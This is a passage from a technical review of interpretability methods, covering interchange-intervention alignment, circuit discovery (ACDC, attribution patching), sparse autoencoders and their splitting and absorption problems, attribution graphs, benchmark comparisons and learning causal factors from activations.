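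In the GPT-2 example, the inputs fell into two groups, one in which "p and q" is false and one in which it is true. Because the location mainly tracks r, swaps within the first group carry over the source's answer, and swaps within the second leave the answer true, as predicted. Swaps between the groups can produce a different output from the one predicted. Suppose "p and q" is true in the base, and both "p and q" and r are false in the source. The high-level model predicts that the output will become false, matching the source's. But the swap changes only r, so "p and q" keeps the output true.

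The split suggested that "p and q" was a separate variable, so the researchers added it and repeated the procedure. DAS found an almost perfect alignment for it late in the input and a weaker one at an earlier token and layer. They grouped the inputs again at the weaker location. In one of the new groups, p was always false, which suggested that p was a separate component. After two passes they had the full model, in which p and q produce "p and q", which combines with r to give the answer. Separate DAS runs then located r where the answer had scored 0.78, and p where "p and q" had scored only moderately.

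"(p or r) and (q or r)" gives the same answer as "(p and q) or r" for every input, but Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 does not use this formula. Their main evidence is that the network has a location for "p and q", which the alternative never computes. They searched only along single directions, which limited DAS's ability to construct a variable of its own. Searching for "p or r" and "q or r" would have tested the alternative more directly.

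### From a group of inputs to a variable

The other two experiments began with hypotheses about pretrained language models, and the groups helped less in finding replacements for them. In the entity-binding task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then must say who filled a certain container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the relevant statement's position in the list. At layer 15, only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last, and poorly for the fourth to ninth.

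A classifier that used only the statement's position selected a set of inputs with an IIA of 90%. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. The inputs it selected had an IIA of 98%, so the activations carry information about when the hypothesis holds that position alone does not. Earlier researchers had found the weakness for middle statements by checking positions one by one. The grouping recovered it automatically but did not show what the network does for those statements.

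In the factual-recall task, Llama-3.1-8B completes sentences such as "People in Paris speak…". A version of DAS searched for a subspace that holds a city's language separately from its country, continent and other attributes. IIA on new examples was 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were interchangeable. The method found one group of mainly English-speaking cities and one of mainly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities formed a group with a very low score. Li and colleagues infer that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

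Even that may be too generous, because when both cities are English-speaking, the high-level model predicts that the output stays "English", and a swap that does nothing would pass. A subspace with no connection to language could therefore produce the same groups. The MQNLI study guarded against this by requiring at least one swap in each set to change the output. The same caution applies to the GPT-2 inputs in which "p and q" is true, since they all have the same answer. In the entity-binding task, by contrast, the successful group covers four different positions, so many of its swaps have to change the answer to pass.

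In all three experiments, the algorithm returned lists of inputs, which people then described. This was easiest for GPT-2, where the researchers knew the formula. One of their classifiers used the truth values of p, q and r as features, the same values used in the model they hoped to recover. The SAE-based classifier did not need these labels, and its predictions mostly agreed, so the groups were not an artefact of the labelling. But predicting an input's group is easier than naming what the group's members have in common. For the cities, the most important SAE features were only loosely related to languages, and the pattern became clear when the researchers looked at the cities themselves.

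The researchers also decided which split warranted a new variable and where to look for it next. They describe the method as a structured search within a task that someone has already interpreted. They tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors could add up until no large group remains.

### Different models for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of grouping to assign different inputs to different models, rather than to find one better model. Their first example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They wrote seven candidate models, each with one intermediate variable that holds one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three.

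DAS searched for each variable in every layer. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the complete sum remained. In between, the partial sums had middling scores. X + Y scored higher than the other two, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y. The network apparently doesn't move from one stage to the next all at once, so at a given layer it may have added X and Y for some inputs but not others.

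A combined model divides the possible inputs into parts and uses a different candidate model for each. For example, the network might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. For each input, the variables of the unused candidates stay empty.

The model with only the complete sum is available for inputs that fit nothing else. It has an IIA of 100% at every layer, but makes no claim about intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and define the strength, or coverage, of a combined model as

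coverage = 1 − (number of inputs assigned to the trivial model) ÷ (number of possible inputs).

Faithfulness is IIA, and it trades off against coverage. Assigning everything to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero coverage. A more informative model gives full coverage if everything is assigned to it, but many swaps may fail.

To divide the inputs among the candidates, a computer scores every pair of inputs under each candidate. A pair gets 1 if swaps in both directions work, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. For each candidate, the computer collects inputs, starting with the best-connected, as long as the average score stays above a chosen threshold. The candidate with the largest collection gets those inputs, and the process repeats with the remaining inputs. The trivial model gets any inputs that no candidate can handle.

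Another network learned to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". Some candidates follow the expression from the inside out, and others first move the outer "not" inwards. With the threshold at 100%, no single candidate in the comparison covered more than half of the expressions. Combining a candidate that stores X with one that stores X after applying any "not" directly before it covered 75%, and another pair covered 88%. Combinations also covered more inputs than their individual members in the addition task when the threshold was 90% or higher.

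At a threshold of 80%, every candidate and every combination covered all the expressions, so coverage no longer distinguished between them. An 80% threshold is not very demanding for a task with only two possible outputs, because random guesses would match half of the predictions. The trade-off is therefore informative only at strict thresholds.

Even there, coverage partly reflects the freedom to choose the parts. The faithfulness score counts only swaps between inputs in the same part, so moving an input to another part can remove its failures from the count. There are 3⁶⁴ ways, or about 3 × 10³⁰, to divide 64 expressions among two candidates and the trivial model. Unless someone finds a rule for membership, such as "X is at most 3", each part is just a list of inputs, and the combined model describes which inputs fit which candidate without explaining why the network would treat them differently.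 The classifier that Li and colleagues later added is one way to look for such a rule.

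## Circuits and features found without a hypothesis

The circuit-first search in tiny XOR networks started from the network's parts, without a formula in advance. It tested almost every subset of connections, which nobody can do for a language model, since even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its main components. Researchers have therefore developed ways to find the parts that matter for a task with less computation, and ways to split activations into units without deciding beforehand what the units should mean.

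### Finding the connections that matter

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), an algorithm that automates circuit-finding work researchers had done by hand. Faster methods have since overtaken ACDC but keep the same set-up.

In one of their tasks, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The researcher supplies such prompts together with contrast prompts that lack the behaviour, for example the same sentence with 1501 as the first year, which rules out hardly any ending. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

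1. Take one connection into the current component and replace the value it carries with its value on the contrast prompt.
2. Run the network on the original prompt and compare its output probabilities with those of the intact network. The comparison uses the KL divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical.
3. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.
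4. When all connections into this component have had their turn, move on to the next component towards the input.

On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. In one other case, the result depended on the order in which ACDC tried the connections. This can happen when two connections carry the same information, because ACDC deletes whichever it tries first and keeps the other.

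ACDC needs a separate run of the network for every connection, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For a connection that carries the value e, and a metric m that measures the behaviour, the estimated effect of the replacement is

(e on the contrast prompt − e on the task prompt) · ∂m/∂e.

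According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the circuit consists of the k connections whose estimated effects are largest in magnitude.

The estimate assumes that the metric changes along a straight line. Suppose m = ReLU(e − 3), with e = 4 on the task prompt and e = 0 on the contrast prompt. The replacement lowers m from 1 to 0, but the gradient at e = 4 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (0 − 4) = −4. A later variant uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. With five evenly spaced points, the gradient is 1 at one point and 0 at the other four, so the estimate becomes −4 × 0.2 = −0.8, close to the true change of −1.

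The circuit track of *MIB* compares such methods. One of its scores measures the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the whole network's over a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is best. For indirect object identification in the language model Qwen-2.5, integrated gradients scored 0.02, plain attribution patching 0.15 and a random circuit 0.72. Actually replacing each connection scored 0.49, worse than the first two methods. That may be because it takes so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples, or because the effect of removing one connection poorly predicts the effect of removing many together.

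None of these methods needs a high-level model, but the researcher still makes several choices that affect the circuit:

- **The contrast prompts.** In indirect object identification, if the contrast prompt replaces one name with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random one instead of over the other person in the sentence, and the circuit may differ. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two small transformers with known algorithms. It did badly with contrast prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it replaced values with zeros.
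- **The metric.** Attribution patching cannot use the KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum in the unmodified network, so its gradient is zero and every connection gets a score of zero. Researchers often use the gap between the network's scores for two answers instead, which picks out whatever separates those two answers.
- **The threshold, or the number of connections to keep.** *MIB* avoids this choice by scoring circuits of many sizes, but anyone who wants a single circuit has to make it.

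Researchers also choose the task and decide whether the parts are whole layers, attention heads or single neurons. Of the two definitions of a good circuit, one favours parts that improve performance on the task, and the other favours any part that affects the network's behaviour, including parts that cause mistakes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports different winners under the two definitions in the later competition on the same benchmark.

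The resulting circuit is a list of components and connections. In the year task, people had to work out that some early components respond to "17" and that later ones raise the probability of larger numbers.

### Feature dictionaries

A component is often too coarse to correspond to a single variable, and many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is represented by a direction in activation space that spans many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions from the activations alone.

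Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of features f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

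‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

over a large collection of text. The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds x. The second is a penalty on active features, for example the sum of their values, and λ sets its weight. In one of their SAEs for GPT-2 small, x has 768 entries and f has 24,576, of which about 43 are active at a time.

Such features are candidate variables because each has a value on every input, and an experimenter can overwrite that value mid-run, as with a neuron. Nobody has to name a concept before training, and people or language models label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. But the training loss does not depend on how later layers use a feature, so a feature with a clear label may have no effect on the output, and researchers have to test for an effect separately.

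### Units that change with the dictionary

If SAEs found the network's own variables, a larger SAE should add the ones a smaller SAE missed and leave the rest unchanged. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one then reconstructed the activations better.

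Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Many others were narrower versions of features in the smaller SAE, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation-mark feature that splits into separate features for question marks, periods and commas. Either level may suit a human reader, but if the network uses "punctuation mark" as one concept, the larger SAE no longer has a feature for it.

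Larger dictionaries can also fuse concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution even though it contains no new information.

The two sets of features give a causal model different variables. The six features correspond to a variable for colour and a variable for shape, so an experimenter can change the colour alone. With the nine features, changing only the colour means turning off "blue square" and turning on "red square", which requires already knowing that the two share a shape.

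Leask and colleagues tested whether such fusion happens in practice by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise trying several sizes for each task.

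The sparsity penalty can also make a general feature fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features that detect a word's first letter. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Turning off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature's direction, turning that feature off no longer had a significant effect.

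Training favours this because it lowers the penalty. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" has the activation u + v. Two separate features rebuild it with a value of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the direction (u + v)/√2 rebuilds it equally well with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature must then be zero on "short", because otherwise the SAE would add u twice.

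Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. An SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's latent for the general feature stopped activating on inputs that contained both. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that mathematical derivations of absorption cover only an idealised family of solutions, so they don't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. It also reports that narrow dictionaries merge features that should be separate. Changing the width to reduce one of these faults may therefore introduce the other.

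An absorbed feature is a poor high-level variable even if its label is nearly right. The "starts with S" feature is zero on "short", as if the word began with another letter. An interchange intervention with "short" as the source word would copy that zero into the other run and fail, even though the network represents the first letter and uses it.

### Linking features on one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic combined feature dictionaries with circuit discovery in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate a calculation instead of rebuilding activations. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. In their cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs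 of that layer and all later layers.

Replacing every MLP with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back in so that the two models match exactly. They also fix the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, at their values for that prompt.

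With these fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum. If a source feature s has value a_s and connects to a target feature t with weight w_st, the edge between them has the value a_s · w_st, and t's input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, sources with values 4 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1 contribute 2 and −1, so t's input is 1. The resulting network of features and edges is called an attribution graph.

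In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths to "DAG", one from each of the last three words. Features for "Digital" promote features that make the model say a word beginning with D, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. The researchers found these paths without first proposing an algorithm for acronyms.

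The researchers had to simplify the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour, but it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for an image generator, reports medians after pruning of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features.

To make a diagram like the one for "DAG", people group features that seem to play similar roles into supernodes. Several later projects automate this step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses additional prompts to reduce the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that have similar causes and similar effects. It sets the combined similarity to zero if either one is negative, because features with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions.

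*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead has a language model group the features by their descriptions. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, the paper reports a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. The procedure ignores a feature's layer, token position and effects on other features, so it groups features by apparent meaning rather than by causal role. The right grouping depends on what it will be used for, and the criteria in *ADAG* are also based on the uses its developers had in mind.

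The graph may also misdescribe the original network. The replacement model matches the network exactly on the chosen prompt, but could reach the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original network and found that the effects generally matched the graph in direction, with some deviations. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. In the acronym example, "National" hardly affects the output in the graph, probably because its main effect is on attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

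### From a graph to a high-level model

The acronym graph looks close to an algorithm and suggests one that is easy to write down. Its variables V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the first letters of the last three words, each with 26 possible values, and its output joins the three letters. This high-level model predicts that replacing V₁ with its value from a prompt about "The National Baking Analytics Group" will change "DAG" to "BAG".

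The graph contains features that were active for D on one prompt, but not the variable V₁ itself. Other features may be active for B on another prompt, and someone has to decide that all these features represent different values of one variable. In causal abstraction, this means merging many low-level variables into one and specifying how their activations translate into letters. Someone also has to write the function that joins the letters, because the graph's weights depend on the attention patterns of a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also examined weights that hold across prompts and used them to study the addition of small numbers, but these weights are often harder to interpret because unrelated features interfere with one another.

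| Method | What it returns | What a high-level model still needs |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and attribution patching | components and connections that affect a chosen behaviour | what each component represents, its possible values, and the functions between them |
| SAE | thousands of features with a value on every input | a choice of relevant features, groups with named values, and the functions between them |
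| Attribution graph | active features and their linear effects on one prompt | variables that cover many prompts, and functions that hold for all of them |

These steps can turn the output of an unsupervised method into a hypothesis that interchange interventions can test. People have usually done them by inspecting examples, so their ideas about the task enter after the search instead of before it.

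### How features compare on known variables

The causal-variable track of *MIB* lets researchers directly compare learned features with supervised alignment. The benchmark supplies the high-level models, the pairs of inputs and four language models. A participant supplies an invertible map from activations to features and a list of the features that hold a given variable. The score is IIA on examples that the language model answers correctly.

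DAS learns its subspace from the high-level model's predictions. SAE features, neurons and principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) are defined without them, but someone still has to choose which of these hold the variable. *MIB* chooses them by training a mask that selects features, again using the high-level model's predictions. The table gives the average IIA over all layers of Llama-3.1, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. The first two rows concern the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, and the other three, facts about cities.

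| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
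| Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS scores highest in every row, and SAE features score lower than neurons in every row. The baseline for the city scores is about 50%, because half of the prompts ask about a different attribute, and a method that changed nothing would get those right. Relative to this baseline, SAE features barely isolate a city's country, and even DAS only partly isolates it.

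Later entries have changed the top rankings. The simpler of the two non-linear extensions of DAS in the 2025 competition raised the average score in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 63% to 72% for its language. The organisers want further controls before they accept that the language model itself uses the features found. The linear method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* beat the published DAS scores on most of the multiple-choice comparisons, partly because it trained on more data and for longer, but it did worse than DAS on the facts about cities.

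*From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns features without supervision by dividing activation space into regions, each with a centre and its own directions of variation. On facts about cities, these features beat SAE features and principal components by 3 to 16 points, and beat neurons in five of six comparisons. The poor results of SAEs are therefore not evidence that unsupervised features in general are worse than neurons. Here too, a supervised mask selected the relevant features.

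The comparison measures how well each kind of feature isolates a variable that someone has already named. DAS should score highest, since it is the only one of the original methods that builds its features for that variable, and *MIB* treats its score as a reference level for unsupervised methods. SAE features scored poorly even when selected by a mask fitted to that variable, which someone exploring an unfamiliar network would not have. Splitting and absorption may partly explain the poor scores, because they spread one human concept over many features.

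The scores are weaker evidence about whether a dictionary contains variables that people have not thought of, because even a perfect feature for such a variable would add nothing to the score. A low score is also as ambiguous here as it was for the carry in addition.

Grading discovery would require networks whose variables are known to the graders but not given to the method. The circuit track has one such network, which researchers trained to identify indirect objects through a known circuit. A method scores well if it ranks the circuit's connections above the others, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best method scored 0.81, random scores gave 0.44, and actually replacing each connection gave 0.28. The variable track has no comparable test that would require a method to propose the variable itself.

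## Learning a high-level model from activations alone

With circuits and feature dictionaries, people still have to decide which activations are values of the same variable and how the variables depend on one another. An older line of work tries to calculate the answers. It starts by defining two low-level states as the same high-level value if they have the same effects, which doesn't require naming anything.

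### Grouping states by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, applied this definition to images. They asked what it is about an image that causes some behaviour T, such as a neuron firing or a person answering yes. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)),

where man(I = i) means that an experimenter shows image i and changes nothing else. The cause of T is then a variable whose value is the image's causal class.

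Grouping the images from observation alone can give different groups. In the main example, horizontal bars in an image make T more likely. Vertical bars have no effect on T, but a hidden factor H both produces vertical bars and makes T more likely. Suppose H is on half the time, and T has a probability of 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar and 0.3 if H is on.

| Bars in the image | Probability of T, observed | Probability of T, image shown by an experimenter |
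|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Observation separates the images into four groups, which experiments merge into two. Chalupka and colleagues prove that images with the same observed probability almost always have the same causal effect. Experiments therefore normally merge observed groups without splitting them, and one experiment per group is enough, however many images there are. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. For example, if the causal bar and the hidden factor each added 0.4 to the probability, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.5, despite their different effects.

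In a simulation of this example, a small neural network learned the causal classes and then edited images to switch the cause on or off. Almost 40% of its first edits failed. After twenty rounds of testing the edits and retraining, about 6% failed, and the edits did not change the vertical bars.

The same definition recovers the variable L from the hand-built equality network, without any mention of equality. Two pairs of values that h₁ and h₂ take on real inputs belong to the same group if they lead to the same answer for every value of h₃ and h₄. The pair (0, 0) leads to "true" exactly when h₃ and h₄ are both zero. Every other pair, such as (2, 0) or (0, 5), leads to "true" exactly when h₃ or h₄ is not zero. These two groups are the two values of L.

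But someone had to single out h₁ and h₂, because grouping the states of the whole first layer only separates those that lead to "true" from those that lead to "false", which reproduces the output O. Someone also has to choose the effect. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) defines the groups relative to an effect variable, so choosing a different effect can give a different high-level variable. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups the states of both the cause and the effect, but the result is still one cause and one effect, not a graph with intermediate steps.

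Grouping by effects avoids the common mistake of merging values that have different effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who treats two cheap insurance plans as one. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one plan and 10% under the other, so "switch to a cheap plan" has no definite effect. Xia and Bareinboim treat the switch as a random choice between the plans. If a company offers the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, the success rate after the switch is 74%. At a company with the opposite ratio, it is 26%. A method that compresses activations without regard to their effects, as a sparse autoencoder does, can produce variables with this defect.

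### Neurons that communicate through a few factors

Saulus and colleagues try to learn several variables and the graph between them at once. Their main assumption comes from genetics. In *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs*, Lopez, Hütter and colleagues (2022) wanted to learn how thousands of genes influence one another, which is infeasible if any gene may influence any other independently. They assumed that all influence passes through a small number of hidden factors, because genes often act in groups. They used the factors to find the graph between genes, whereas Saulus and colleagues treat the factors as the high-level model.

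In an example with five neurons and two factors, neurons X₁ and X₂ feed the factor Z₁, which feeds X₃ and X₄. Those two neurons feed the factor Z₂, which feeds X₅. The matrix Q records which neurons feed which factors, and the matrix R records which factors feed which neurons.

| Neuron | Q: feeds Z₁ | Q: feeds Z₂ | R: receives from Z₁ | R: receives from Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
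| X₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One neuron influences another if some factor receives from the first and feeds the second. The adjacency matrix A, which lists all influences between neurons, is therefore the Boolean product

A = Q ◇ Rᵀ, with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1 for at least one factor k.

It works like ordinary matrix multiplication, except that two routes between the same neurons still count as 1. Here the product is

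| From | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying in the other order, Rᵀ ◇ Q, gives the graph between factors. Its only 1 is in the row of Z₁ and the column of Z₂, because X₃ and X₄ receive input from Z₁ and feed into Z₂. The high-level graph is therefore Z₁ → Z₂.

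The smallest number of factors that can reproduce A is its Boolean rank. Low rank is a strong restriction because, with 96 neurons and three factors, the 576 entries of Q and R determine all 9,216 entries of A. Lopez and colleagues prove that in large random graphs of this kind, adding or removing a single connection almost always raises the rank. In the example, deleting only the connection from X₂ to X₃ would make a third factor necessary. The restriction helps a search ignore accidental patterns in the data, but a few irregular connections can exclude the true graph from the search.

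### Why the factors form a causal abstraction

Saulus and colleagues prove that the model over the factors is a causal abstraction of the model over the neurons if neurons influence one another only through factors and the factors have no randomness of their own.

Suppose the five neurons follow the formulas

Z₁ = X₁ + X₂, X₃ = 2Z₁, X₄ = −Z₁, Z₂ = X₃ + X₄, X₅ = 3Z₂.

Leaving out the neurons gives the high-level formula Z₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₁ = Z₁. With X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, both factors are 3. Fixing X₃ at 10 changes Z₂ in the network to 10 − 3 = 7. In the high-level model, the matching intervention replaces the formula for Z₂ with 10 − Z₁, which also gives 7. The proof extends this agreement from factor to factor through the graph, for every permitted intervention on the neurons and any distribution of inputs.

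The high-level intervention here changes how Z₂ depends on Z₁, whereas an interchange intervention fixes a variable at a value. Fixing Z₂ at a value requires setting both X₃ and X₄. The result also allows a neuron to feed several factors, so the abstraction need not be constructive (built from disjoint blocks of neurons). The theorem is not surprising, since it assumes that all influence passes through the factors. Finding the factors when only the neurons are visible is the harder problem.

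### The anchor assumption

Different factors can produce the same A. For example, we could split Z₁ into two factors that both take X₁ and X₂ as inputs, one feeding X₃ and the other feeding X₄, without changing any connection between neurons.

To exclude such alternatives, Saulus and colleagues assume that every factor has at least one in-anchor, a neuron that feeds only that factor, and one out-anchor, a neuron that receives only from that factor. The idea comes from topic modelling, where an anchor word belongs to only one topic. In the example, X₁ and X₂ are the in-anchors of Z₁. X₃ and X₄ are the out-anchors of Z₁ and the in-anchors of Z₂, and X₅ is the out-anchor of Z₂. After the split, X₁ and X₂ would each feed two factors, so neither half of Z₁ would have an in-anchor.

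An anchor's row or column in A shows the connections of one factor only. For example, the row of X₁ lists exactly the neurons that Z₁ feeds. A neuron that fed both factors would have the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which combines two patterns. A computer can therefore find the in-anchors by looking for non-empty rows that contain no smaller non-empty row, and the out-anchors by doing the same with columns. Saulus and colleagues prove that A has only one factorisation of this kind, up to the order of the factors. Recovering A from data requires further assumptions, including that each factor has at least two inputs and that the neurons have no unmeasured common causes.

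The theorem determines the links but not each factor's scale. Z₁ could be the sum of X₁ and X₂, or twice that sum plus one, if the formulas for X₃ and X₄ are adjusted to match. If the formulas on one side of the factors are linear and a few technical conditions hold, only the scale and zero point are undetermined. If the formulas on both sides are non-linear, a factor can be any invertible function of the true one.

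Saulus and colleagues argue that in a large network some neurons probably contribute to only one concept. This is plausible for many concepts, but it is not true of the two-unit network that stores u = L + R and v = L − R. Each unit receives input from both L and R, so neither variable has an out-anchor. DAS can handle this case, but it needs the predictions of a supplied model.

Some patterns of connections cannot satisfy the anchor assumption. Suppose three neurons each feed two of three later neurons, and each leaves out a different one. Three factors can reproduce this pattern, with either one factor per sending neuron or one per receiving neuron. The first has no out-anchors and the second has no in-anchors, so neither satisfies the assumption.

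A fully connected network causes the opposite problem. Every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, so two factors reproduce the wiring of three hidden layers, one for each step between layers. All the anchors are present, so the theorem yields this factorisation, but its two "concepts" are the first and second layers. To find anything more informative, a method has to learn a graph sparser than the wiring that includes only the influences that matter most.

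### How the training works

The training procedure extends the one that Lopez and colleagues designed for genes. The researcher supplies recorded activations, some of them from runs in which an experimenter overwrote a few neurons, and the number of factors. Each step of training then goes as follows:

1. For every neuron and factor, draw one of three options: the neuron feeds the factor, the factor feeds the neuron, or they have no link.
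2. Compute each factor from the recorded activations of the neurons that feed it, and predict each neuron from the factors that feed it.
3. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations, leaving out neurons that the experimenter overwrote.
4. Adjust the formulas and the probabilities of the links to improve the predictions. Penalties apply if the graph has cycles, if a factor lacks an anchor, or if there are too many links.

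For a layered network, the first penalty also requires a factor's inputs to come from earlier layers than its outputs. Links are limited to a fifth of the possible neuron–factor pairs. With 96 neurons and three factors, that allows about 57 links, so at least 39 neurons belong to no factor. Under some smoothness conditions, better predictions also tighten the bound on how far the learned model can be from a causal abstraction.

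### Simulations and a network that divides by six

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on artificial systems with known factors and guaranteed anchors. The systems had 16, 64 or 128 variables and three, six or eight factors, and the researchers gave the method the correct number of factors. For each system, they trained dozens of models with different settings and kept the one that predicted new data best. They then matched the learned factors to the true ones and measured the correlation between them.

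When at least one side of the formulas was linear, the average correlation was 0.83. Perfect recovery would give 1, but poor recovery can also score well above 0. In a subset of these systems, mixing the true factors by a random rotation still left correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with the originals. The learned factors in the same systems scored between 0.73 and 0.93, beating the mixed factors in every case by margins that ranged from small to large.

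With non-linear formulas on both sides, the average fell to 0.63. Theory predicts some drop, because the factors are then determined only up to an invertible function. A measure that allows for curved relationships gave 0.70 for the small systems and 0.79 for the larger ones, but other measures that should also allow for them did not improve in the same way. Saulus and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy and call for tests on more graphs.

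In the simplest setting, training without any interventions worked about as well (0.83) as training with them (0.81). When the researchers tested the factors under interventions absent from training, the correlation was still 0.85. All these scores compare the values of the factors and do not measure whether the method drew the right arrows between them.

The test on real neural networks used five small networks that decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. A person would check whether the number is even and whether its digits sum to a multiple of 3. The method learned three factors for each network from activations in ordinary runs and in runs where the researchers overwrote one neuron at a time. The table gives the correlation between each property and its best-matching factor, averaged over the networks.

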